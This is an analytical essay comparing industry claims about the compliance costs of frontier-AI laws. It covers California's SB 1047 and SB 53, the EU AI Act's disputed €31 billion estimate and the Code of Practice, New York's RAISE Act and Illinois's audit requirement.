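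These broader warnings probably mattered more to a governor than a developer's legal bill did. The Chamber told Newsom that California had 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom began his veto message with a similar count, 32 of the 50, although this doesn't show that the letters persuaded him.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic assessed its own policy, the original bill and the amended bill within a month, so its letters are easier to compare with each other than letters from different companies.

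On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches and found the policy "a reasonable burden" for any company able to spend more than $100 million on training a model. It considered the safety protocols in the bill "broadly similar in spirit" to that policy and to the frameworks that 16 companies had promised in Seoul, so it thought such companies could bear the bill's central duty.

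Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the July version of the bill, the state could sue a developer for large penalties because its protocol fell short of a standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough to write that standard. Its leaders had worked on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy for months, and the policy's first use on a product still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic said officials with less experience might require expensive tests that did little for safety.

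Anthropic proposed that developers publish a protocol but decide what to put in it. The state could act if a company had no protocol, failed to follow the one it had or made false statements about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. This would have reduced the direct cost of meeting official standards, but a developer with a poor protocol would still have faced a large expected liability.

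The company also wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, because it said a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. It wanted the whistleblower rules to leave out contractors, who it said numbered in the thousands and potentially the hundreds of thousands.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". It said the bill included many of its proposed amendments but left out many others.

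| Provision | July version | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | New Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, some powers moved to the existing Government Operations Agency |
| Enforcement before harm | Large penalties possible without any harm | Much narrower, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
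| Content of the safety protocol | Had to meet set standards and consider state guidance | Details up to the developer, state guidance not binding |
| Outside audits | Required | Still required, and the agency could set binding rules for auditors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | No change |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | No change |
| Whistleblower rules | Broader than Anthropic wanted | Anthropic's objections not addressed |

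Anthropic's view of the bill improved because the text had changed in the places it cared about most. The "reasonable burden" it described in July came from a policy it had written and could revise whenever it liked, while the burden it called "feasible" in August came from a law. Anthropic called the August burden feasible "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse", which means it thought the burden was justified, not necessarily small.

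The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but was "not certain of this". It expected the remaining burdens to be manageable if officials applied the law judiciously. It gave no figure in either letter, although it had already used its own policy on two launches and could have said how many people that took.

Anthropic's judgment may not apply to other developers, because it already had a safety framework and a company without one would have had to create one. Anthropic also told Newsom that it invested heavily in safety and wanted the law to spread that practice across the industry, which would have raised costs for less careful rivals.

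### What the labs had already promised

Wiener answered OpenAI on the day of its letter. He wrote that SB 1047 asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing", which he described as testing their models for catastrophic risk, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He added that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to California's Attorney General and a state board, but not to anything the bill required a developer to do.

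Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that Wiener also claimed OpenAI had acknowledged that the bill could be implemented. OpenAI supported the intent behind some provisions, but it did not write that the bill could be implemented, and it left open whether it could comply with those provisions.

His main claim holds for some of the bill's provisions but not for others.

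| Provision in the final bill | Counterpart in the White House or Seoul pledges |
|---|---|
| Testing for catastrophic risk | Yes, in both |
| Written and published safety protocol | Yes, in the Seoul pledge |
| Ability to shut a model down | Only in part: the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous |
| Yearly independent audit | No, although the White House pledge included testing by outsiders |
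| Penalties and liability | No |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | No |

Testing is the SB 1047 requirement that most closely matches developers' voluntary pledges. The main difference is that the bill would have let the state judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

By late August, SB 1047's requirement for a written protocol closely matched the Seoul pledge. In July, Anthropic had feared that the state would dictate the protocol's contents. After the amendments, it told Newsom that each company could decide the details, much as it could under the pledge. Anthropic saw "very little downside" in requiring companies to have a protocol and be honest about it.

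SB 1047's shutdown rule went further than the companies' Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. It required developers to maintain the technical ability to switch off every copy already in use, which the companies had not promised. The California State Assembly confirmed this requirement in a later analysis.

The shutdown requirement would probably have added little direct cost for a developer that runs a model only on its own servers, since it can already stop serving the model. Andreessen Horowitz feared that the requirement would also cover copies outside the developer's control, which would make compliance impossible for an open model. Wiener said it applied only to models the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism, and that businesses built on a model could suddenly lose access to it.

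The audit would have been a new expense. Unlike the outside red-teamers in the White House pledge, an auditor would have checked whether the company was complying with the law. Anthropic worried that auditors might focus on the wrong things if the state wrote poor rules for them. Neither Anthropic nor the trade coalitions estimated the fee, though an audit is one of the easier items in the bill to price.

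The pledges included nothing like the bill's penalties or liability rules. The extra cost of the liability rules depends on how far they went beyond ordinary tort law. Anthropic thought the bill mostly clarified and strengthened tort law, but Andreessen Horowitz thought it went well beyond existing law, partly because software contracts often prevent customers from suing for financial losses.

The customer checks had the least to do with the pledges. They would have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to collect identifying information from customers and assess whether each customer intended to use the computers for a model covered by the bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed both pledges, but they would have borne this cost as large cloud providers, a role the pledges did not address.

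Anthropic wanted to remove the checks, saying they duplicated existing federal requirements. The SIIA coalition wrote that federal agencies were still developing their rules, and that California's would be "similar but different". Cloud companies would have had little new work if the requirements were duplicates, but might have had to run two sets of checks if they differed. The California Chamber of Commerce predicted that customers would leave American cloud providers to protect their privacy.

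Wiener was therefore right about testing, which was all he had specifically claimed, and largely right about the protocol. His opponents directed most of their detailed complaints at liability, the shutdown rule and the customer checks, where the pledges gave him much less support. In May, the SIIA coalition had called SB 1047 "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". In September, the California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the following year it would support a California executive order or bill along the lines of the White House measures.

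## What companies and trade groups said the EU AI Act would cost

The best-known estimate of the EU AI Act's cost was €31 billion, whereas opponents of SB 1047 gave almost no figures for what a developer would pay. A think tank published the €31 billion estimate in July 2021, and it was still in the headline of an article by the head of a trade group in March 2026. It covers companies that make products such as recruitment software, so it is poor evidence of what the Act costs a frontier developer.

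### Two sets of duties

The AI Act regulates high-risk uses of AI separately from general-purpose models. High-risk uses are those that could seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets into a school. A company that makes a high-risk system must meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and accuracy. It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the rules.

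Those duties fall on many firms, most of which have never trained a large model. Lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models, which fall on a few developers, after the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, so the cost estimates from that year leave them out.

Scaling up the 2021 estimates in proportion to a system's cost would not give a sound estimate for large general-purpose models. The 2021 estimates assume an average system worth about $200,000, and a model that costs $100 million to train is about 500 times as expensive. Reading the rules and filling in forms does not take 500 times as long for the larger model. But the larger model also needs tests that a small company's recruitment software does not, such as whether it helps users make biological weapons. The Future Society, a non-profit, later made a separate estimate for general-purpose models.

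### Where the €31 billion came from

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor described as pro-industry, so the figure was not a developer's account of its own costs.

Mueller drew on research that the Commission had paid for. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, considered an average AI system worth €170,000 and listed the work its maker would have to do under five requirements. They estimated that this work would take about 343 hours of staff time a year and cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. They added €12,800 for a fifth of another employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500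 for data. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of the system's value.

Renda and colleagues then applied this cost to the whole market. In their higher growth scenario, companies in the EU would invest about €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025. Multiplying that by 17.22% gives €31.3 billion, which matches Mueller's total. Their lower scenario gives €13.6 billion.

Both totals are based on the assumptions that the rules cover every AI system in Europe and that no company already does any of the required work. The researchers dropped both later in the study.

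They first subtracted the baseline, the work that companies would do anyway. They had no direct measurements of this, so they assumed that industries using more data were better prepared, and that preparation could save a company at most half the cost. In 2020, the IT industry got the full 50% discount and transport got less than 6%. The average discount rose from 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025 as other industries caught up.

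They then assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and added the cost of conformity assessments, which the 17% figure did not include.

| Calculation, higher growth scenario | Total for 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no discount for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, with the discount | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of AI systems, with the discount | €2.4 billion |
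| The same, plus conformity assessments | €4.4 billion |

The last figure is about a seventh of Mueller's, mainly because it covers a smaller share of systems. The discount removes only about €7 billion.

Renda, Arroyo and four of their co-authors on the study worked at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. In September 2021, CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the €31 billion estimate "grossly exaggerates the cost of the AI Act". It said Mueller had used the upper-bound figure for all AI systems without clearly explaining why.

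### How much AI is high-risk?

Mueller defended his number to Tech Monitor, saying that up to 35% of the European economy was in sectors exposed to the high-risk rules and that the Commission had chosen its 10% figure arbitrarily. He also expected the share to grow, because regulators could add to the list of high-risk uses.

But applying his own 35% share to €31.3 billion gives about €11 billion, around a third of his headline figure. The discount for existing practice would lower that to about €8.5 billion. CEPS also objected to counting whole sectors. In education, for example, the proposal covered systems that assess students or determine access to education, but not every use of AI in a school.

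Mueller was right that the assumed 10% share of high-risk systems was uncertain. Renda and colleagues wrote that the real proportion was unknown and would depend on the legal definition. The Commission gave a range of 5% to 15%. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for a new assessment partly because he thought the definition was too broad for the 10% to be right. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said the debate depended on what fraction of systems would be high-risk.

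The 17% could also be too low. Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. The researchers left out most legal fees because these varied so much. They also did not estimate the sales a company loses while it waits for certification, which they called a major opportunity cost.

Higher wages alone would not account for the €31 billion figure. Doubling the cost of all the staff time in the 17% would raise the annual cost per system from €29,277 to about €53,000. With the discount and 10% coverage, the five-year total would then be about €4.4 billion before conformity assessments.

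The European Commission's official estimate was lower than its researchers'. The *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI. Checking compliance could cost another 2% to 5%. The researchers' study had estimated €726 million for compliance in 2025 and about the same amount for conformity assessments.

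The two official-looking numbers are easy to confuse. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) pointed out that the Commission used the study as its main source but left out some categories of cost. They thought Mueller had missed this. A critic could therefore reject the €31 billion figure and still think the Commission's estimate was too low.

### If companies already do the work

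The Commission told Tech Monitor that companies had to make their systems accurate and robust anyway to sell them in a competitive market. Mueller replied that this, if true, undermined the need for the law. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill.

Supporters of SB 1047 used the same baseline argument when they said developers had already promised much of what the bill required. Mueller's reply is a fair challenge to it, because a law that costs little because it changes nothing also achieves little. But a law can cost careful companies almost nothing while forcing careless ones to spend a lot, and most of the benefit would then come from the careless ones. An average discount of 36% doesn't show this difference between companies.

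### The bill for a small company

Mueller's second widely repeated figure was €400,000, the most a small business could expect to pay to comply with the Act for one high-risk product. ITIF, his centre's parent organisation, said this cost would reduce profits by 40% at a European firm that deployed such a system.

The study does contain a figure close to €400,000. One expert on medical software estimated that a company with 100 employees and no quality management system would pay up to €330,050 to set one up and get its first product assessed. Upkeep would add €71,400 a year, for a first-year maximum of €401,450.

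Mueller applied the figure to businesses with up to 50 employees. For a company with 50 employees, Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year if it had no quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it had one. They also wrote that companies that buy a certified AI system and use it unchanged would not pay for the assessment directly, though developers would pass on some of the cost in the price.

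The 40% figure also depends on the company's profit and the year. A cost of €400,000 is 40% of profits only if the company makes a profit of €1 million a year. In the second year, the same company would pay €71,400 in upkeep, or about 7% of its profits. That is still a burden, and a startup with no profits would have to cover these costs with investors' money.

Both of Mueller's claims were still in use in March 2026, when Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the trade group DIGITALEUROPE, argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* for postponing the Act's deadlines. The €31 billion figure appears only in the headline. The article gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year and warns of losses of up to 40% of profits and a 20% fall in AI investment.

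Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. She cited the 2021 study for the lower number, but €319,000 was the study's maximum for a company of that size. The higher number appears to be the sum of three costs from a German study, including €300,000 for annual operations, which is not an initial cost.

She was writing about makers of machines and medical devices, which she stressed already follow some of the world's strictest safety rules. Many of them would therefore already have a quality management system, which would put them in the study's cheaper group, with costs of €159,000 to €202,000.

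Her better evidence was a single case, a manufacturer that had developed an AI camera to stop animals from triggering a safety barrier and shutting down production at night. The company abandoned the project after looking at the documentation, testing and monitoring that the Act required. She did not name the company or give the amounts, so outsiders cannot check whether the Act was the main reason. But a count of staff hours would miss this kind of opportunity cost.

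She mixed up the two sets of duties in her other example. A car company's employees were creating 300 small AI apps a week, and she feared that each could count as a new generative AI model with its own paperwork. The Act distinguishes an app from the model it is built on, so making the app does not by itself give the company a model developer's duties.

### OpenAI's case in Brussels

OpenAI wanted to keep its models out of the high-risk category. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the company's lobbying, using Commission documents obtained for TIME. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September, the company repeated the concern in a seven-page white paper sent to officials.

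OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, but accepted that others could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that chose a high-risk use rather than on the developer of the underlying model. This would have moved much of the cost from a few large developers to their customers. One practical reason for doing so was that a developer doesn't know every use its customers will find, though customers can't easily inspect the model's training data.

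OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. The company thought labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review.

None of the passages that Perrigo quotes include a cost figure. The most specific burden they describe is delay. OpenAI wanted to be able to make safety updates quickly, without first going through a long official assessment. This was one of OpenAI's stronger points, because a rule that held up a safety fix would take up the developer's time and leave users exposed in the meantime.

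The white paper also described OpenAI's existing safeguards at length and called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read this as a request to let the company regulate itself. He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety work but refused to accept that work as a legal minimum.

His complaint is only partly fair. The high-risk rules would have required more than the safeguards OpenAI described, including formal assessments and records, so OpenAI could have faced new costs even if it was already doing everything it claimed. But the white paper cited those safeguards as a reason to avoid the high-risk category, although they also suggested that complying with some of the rules would be cheap.

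OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was much more enthusiastic about regulation in public. On 16 May 2023, he told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. Losing a licence would stop a developer's business, so this could cost more than anything in the European draft. Later that month, while touring world capitals and calling for global regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

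These positions conflict less than they appear to. Altman proposed licences for the most powerful systems, while OpenAI's 2022 white paper concerned models such as GPT-3, which was no longer the company's best model when he spoke. His threat to leave is harder to reconcile with his calls for regulation, although he withdrew it within days.

In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a version of the Act without the amendment that OpenAI had opposed. This version put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category, with fewer duties than high-risk systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported this category. Other companies had lobbied for similar changes, so it isn't clear how much OpenAI influenced the result.

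### Signing the code of practice

The separate category led to the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. A developer that refused to sign the code still had to comply with the Act and prove its compliance another way.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. He predicted that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe and harm European companies that wanted to build on the models. His claims concern expected liability and wider economic costs, but he gave no figure for either.

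Refusing to sign the code did not necessarily save Meta money. It avoided any commitments that went further than the law, but it had to show compliance by its own method. The Commission had offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, so it and Meta disagreed about whether the code raised or lowered the cost of complying with the law.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Anthropic said the code reflected principles of transparency and safety that it had long supported. The company already had the kind of safety framework the code required. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a commitment to Europe, while urging the EU to do more to help companies build with AI. It later cited the code when lobbying in California.

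Google signed the code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe by departing from copyright law, delaying approvals and exposing trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to other parts, especially those on copyright.

xAI's choice is useful evidence because it separates the safety duties from the rest. The safety chapter closely resembles the Seoul pledge, which xAI and Meta had both signed, but neither pledge deals with copyright. For xAI at least, the safety measures were the acceptable part of the code. Kaplan's short statement doesn't show which chapters Meta objected to most.

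### Asking for more time

Industry groups had complained about the final Act since its adoption. In June 2024, the tech trade group CCIA released *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), about a legal study by Martin Ebers that warned of "unjustified increases in compliance costs". A year later, CCIA's European branch called for a pause in applying the Act.

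On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission ruled out a pause at the time. Mistral signed the Code of Practice shortly after the letter, so its support for a pause did not mean it was unable to comply.

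The best argument for delay was that companies would have too little time to adopt technical standards, the detailed documents that tell them how to meet a legal requirement. *Making digital regulation work*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, predicted that most of the standards would be finished only at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, while most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. Adopting a single standard can take a company 6 to 12 months, and European standards bodies were planning about 35 standards. The essay called for at least 12 more months.

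A company that has to comply before the standards exist may pay to implement its own interpretation of the law, then pay again for changes once the standards are published. This argument doesn't depend on how much AI is high-risk, and a company can make it while accepting the Act's purpose.

The Commission came to support a delay in November 2025, when it proposed the AI Omnibus, a bill to amend the Act. The proposal, which the Council of the European Union published, would also simplify procedures and put the AI Office in charge of overseeing many of the applications built on general-purpose models. A developer that sells both models and applications would then deal with fewer regulators.

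The trade group COCIR's *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* argued that manufacturers faced two or even three layers of rules. It also cited an estimate that regulatory compliance in the EU costs around €500 billion a year. That estimate, which DIGITALEUROPE derived by updating one from 2014, covers regulation across the whole economy, so it doesn't show what the AI Act costs.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

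The Commission had claimed that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also changed rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so changes to the AI Act account for only part of that saving. The €5 billion cannot be subtracted from Mueller's €31 billion, because the two figures cover different laws and years.

A delay also saves less than the full cost of compliance. If the deadline moves from August 2026 to December 2027, the study's company with 100 employees and no quality management system avoids 16 months of upkeep, worth about €95,000 at €71,400 a year. It still has to pay up to €330,050 later to set up the system and get its first product assessed. It saves more if finished standards make that work cheaper, or if the delay spares it from doing the work twice.

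The postponement did little for frontier developers as makers of general-purpose models, because the duties for those models already applied. The AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, the same summer that OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed figures on safety spending. Some of the work those figures cover, such as testing models and investigating incidents, may also help the companies comply with the Act. But the figures do not separate work done for the EU from work the companies would have done anyway, so they don't measure the Act's extra cost.

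## What was said about cost when laws copied the pledges

While the EU delayed part of its AI Act, three American states passed laws on frontier developers. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws mostly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as many of them had promised to do in Seoul.

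In 2024, the most detailed complaints about SB 1047 from companies and trade groups concerned liability and the risk that officials would dictate how to do safety work. If those were the real problems, the complaints should have faded once a bill let developers decide what their frameworks would contain. The main requirement in these bills that neither pledge included was an outside audit, which legislators added, removed and then restored.

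### How SB 53 became lighter

SB 53 set no standard for how safe a model had to be and did not require a shutdown capability. In July 2025, though, Senator Wiener agreed to add a yearly audit by an independent firm, starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that. The committee chose 2030 to give auditors, who were part of a young industry, four years to prepare.

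The audit requirement had been removed from the bill by 5 September. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
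| Theft of model weights | Report every case | Report only if it leads to death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Publish them | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener's office could not say who had asked for which change.

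SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation. If that developer saw a 20% chance of the maximum fine, its expected cost would be $200,000 under SB 53, compared with $20 million under SB 1047.

The direct cost was also low for a company that already published detailed reports on its models. SB 53 lets a developer put the required transparency report inside a system card, so such a company might have to add only a few items.

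### The objections that remained

SB 53 drew much less opposition than SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047. The Assembly committee's September list for SB 53 had nine opponents, four of which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because one trade group can represent many companies.

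Chamber of Progress stayed opposed. In July it told legislators that SB 53 created "impractical burdens" and would make startups spend time documenting speculative risks. This claim about direct cost fitted the bill poorly, because SB 53 covered only developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The final version reserved the fuller duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the San Francisco Public Press, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both conditions.

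The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were closer to accepting the bill. In July, they repeated the liability complaint from 2024, warning of "substantial compliance costs" if developers had to prevent every risk from models that other people had modified. By September, they were asking Wiener to make clear that a developer's duties ended once an outsider had substantially changed its model.

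Their other September complaints were mostly about paperwork. They thought that a $1 million fine was excessive for a clerical error, that 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident, and that the state did not need quarterly summaries of internal risks.

The complaint about fines had some merit. The July version of the bill capped the fine for an unknowing and harmless violation, such as a late document, at $10,000, and gave a first offender 30 days to fix it. The September version lowered the overall maximum fine but removed both protections, although fines still had to reflect the severity of the violation. The complaint about summaries was weaker, because the bill let a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

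The coalition also wanted SB 53 to cover small developers of dangerous models. This would have imposed costs on the kind of company that Chamber of Progress said could not afford them.

The committee's extracts from these letters contain no estimate of what a developer would spend. The California Legislature (2025) expected the state's emergency office to need perhaps a few million dollars a year to handle reports, and recorded an estimate that planning a public computing cluster would cost the state $2.5 million.

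Trade groups did cite cost figures for other bills. In August 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which opposed SB 53, cited a cost estimate of up to $1 billion for SB 7, a separate bill that would have affected businesses in every sector.

The 2024 explanation therefore fits SB 53 fairly well. Most of the organised opposition disappeared when SB 1047's liability rules and technical mandates were dropped, and the remaining objections were largely about reporting. But some trade groups still opposed SB 53, even though it required little more of the five companies than several of them said they already did.

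### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic had been cautious about SB 1047 even after the amendments. On 8 September 2025, it endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed (Anthropic, 2025). This suggests the company expected the extra cost to be low.

SB 53 was also close to the law Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, with the same 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. The final version left contractors out of the whistleblower rules, as Anthropic had wanted. Wiener's office said Anthropic had provided technical assistance. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the audit requirement was dropped, so the endorsement doesn't show what Anthropic thought an audit would cost.

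Like Wiener's office, Anthropic argued that the law would create a level playing field. Each developer would still pay for its own safety work, but careful developers would lose less business to careless rivals.

### OpenAI's request for credit

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom on 11 August to have California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the EU Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models for national security risks.

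Lehane wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If he was right, SB 53 would have required little new safety work from OpenAI. The extra cost would have come mainly from reporting similar work twice, or from small differences between the rules. Lehane did not estimate either. He also asked California to exempt startups from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear", which suggests that OpenAI thought it could afford them.

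Lehane's proposal would have spared OpenAI more than duplicate paperwork. He described the CAISI work as testing models' national security capabilities, which overlaps with only part of SB 53. The law also requires a public framework, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Under the proposal, a developer could have met California's requirements by agreeing to federal tests, even if it did none of these other things.

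The final law contains a narrower version of the idea. California's emergency office can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules, but only if it is at least as strict.

Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the New York legislators sponsoring the RAISE Act, drew the opposite conclusion from the same European code, citing the companies that had signed it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Their joint statement, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), says the claim that developers could not follow such rules "was always a lie".

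The signatures are good evidence that these companies thought they could comply with rules like those in the code. They don't show that compliance was cheap or that every part of RAISE had a European counterpart. But both sides accepted that the rules overlapped, and the more they overlapped, the less RAISE would have added to a signatory's costs.

### What RAISE would cost

In his memo on the original bill, quoted in MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, Bores said a lab should have a safety plan and have a third party review it. The bill later called for a yearly independent audit, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025).

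Bores described the burden without giving a dollar figure, writing that the act "will not require many changes" from what the vast majority of AI companies were already doing. In his opinion piece *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he compared it to New York's cybersecurity laws of 2017 and 2019, which he said had formalised what responsible companies did anyway. He pointed out that Wall Street had not moved to Delaware.

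The comparison is better evidence against predictions that companies will leave than against warnings about compliance costs, since banks may have stayed and paid a lot to comply. An AI research team might also find it easier to leave than a large bank.

Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports Bores's view that companies had failed to live up to the spirit of their 2023 White House commitments. He said they were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety reports. RAISE would have required new and possibly expensive work from any such company, so this criticism is compatible with his low estimate only if such companies were a small minority.

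The only estimate in hours came from a critic of the bill, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Rinehart used several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how much work it would create for a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

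This is weak evidence, because a language model has no records of what compliance takes. Rinehart said he had used a similar method on three earlier AI bills, and that the models often came close to official estimates but projected higher continuing costs. Those official estimates were also forecasts. By his description, he asked for the total hours needed to comply, so the answers may include work that developers were already doing.

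Even so, the estimates are small for a company of this size. The first-year estimate equals the work of between half and one and a half full-time employees, at 2,000 hours a year each. If lawyers charging $300 an hour did all the work, the highest estimate would cost about $843,000. RAISE applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training, and $843,000 is less than 1% of that. This figure excludes fines, delays and the computing power for any extra tests.

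Rinehart had a better argument about duplication within the bill. He asked why a developer should have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness before releasing a model if an independent auditor had already certified that the developer followed its safety protocol. One possible answer is that a developer can fully comply with a bad protocol, so the audit and the standard would catch different failures, though the developer would still have had to satisfy both.

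Industry groups focused on wider economic costs. The AI Alliance wrote that companies might have to move their research out of New York or stop working with its universities. Advertisements from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". Transformer reports no calculation behind that number.

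RAISE gave the industry more reason to worry about liability than SB 53 did. Its fines were higher, and it would have barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed it was unreasonably dangerous. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The audit requirement was among the provisions New York dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed it as a duty in December. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York removed it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

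### Illinois keeps the audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and calls it the first of its kind in the United States.

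In May, NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that the audit was "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". It argued that the auditing profession was not yet equipped to do the work. A TechNet representative also objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

These claims are more about feasibility than price. If few firms can do the audit, they can charge a lot for it, and a developer that can't find one might break the law through no fault of its own. California's committee had allowed more than four years because of the same problem, while Illinois allowed about 18 months from the signing of its law.

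Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to hire these auditors, endorsed the bill. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The two developers' support makes it unlikely that compliance was impossible for the whole industry. They may have expected enough auditors to be ready by 2028.

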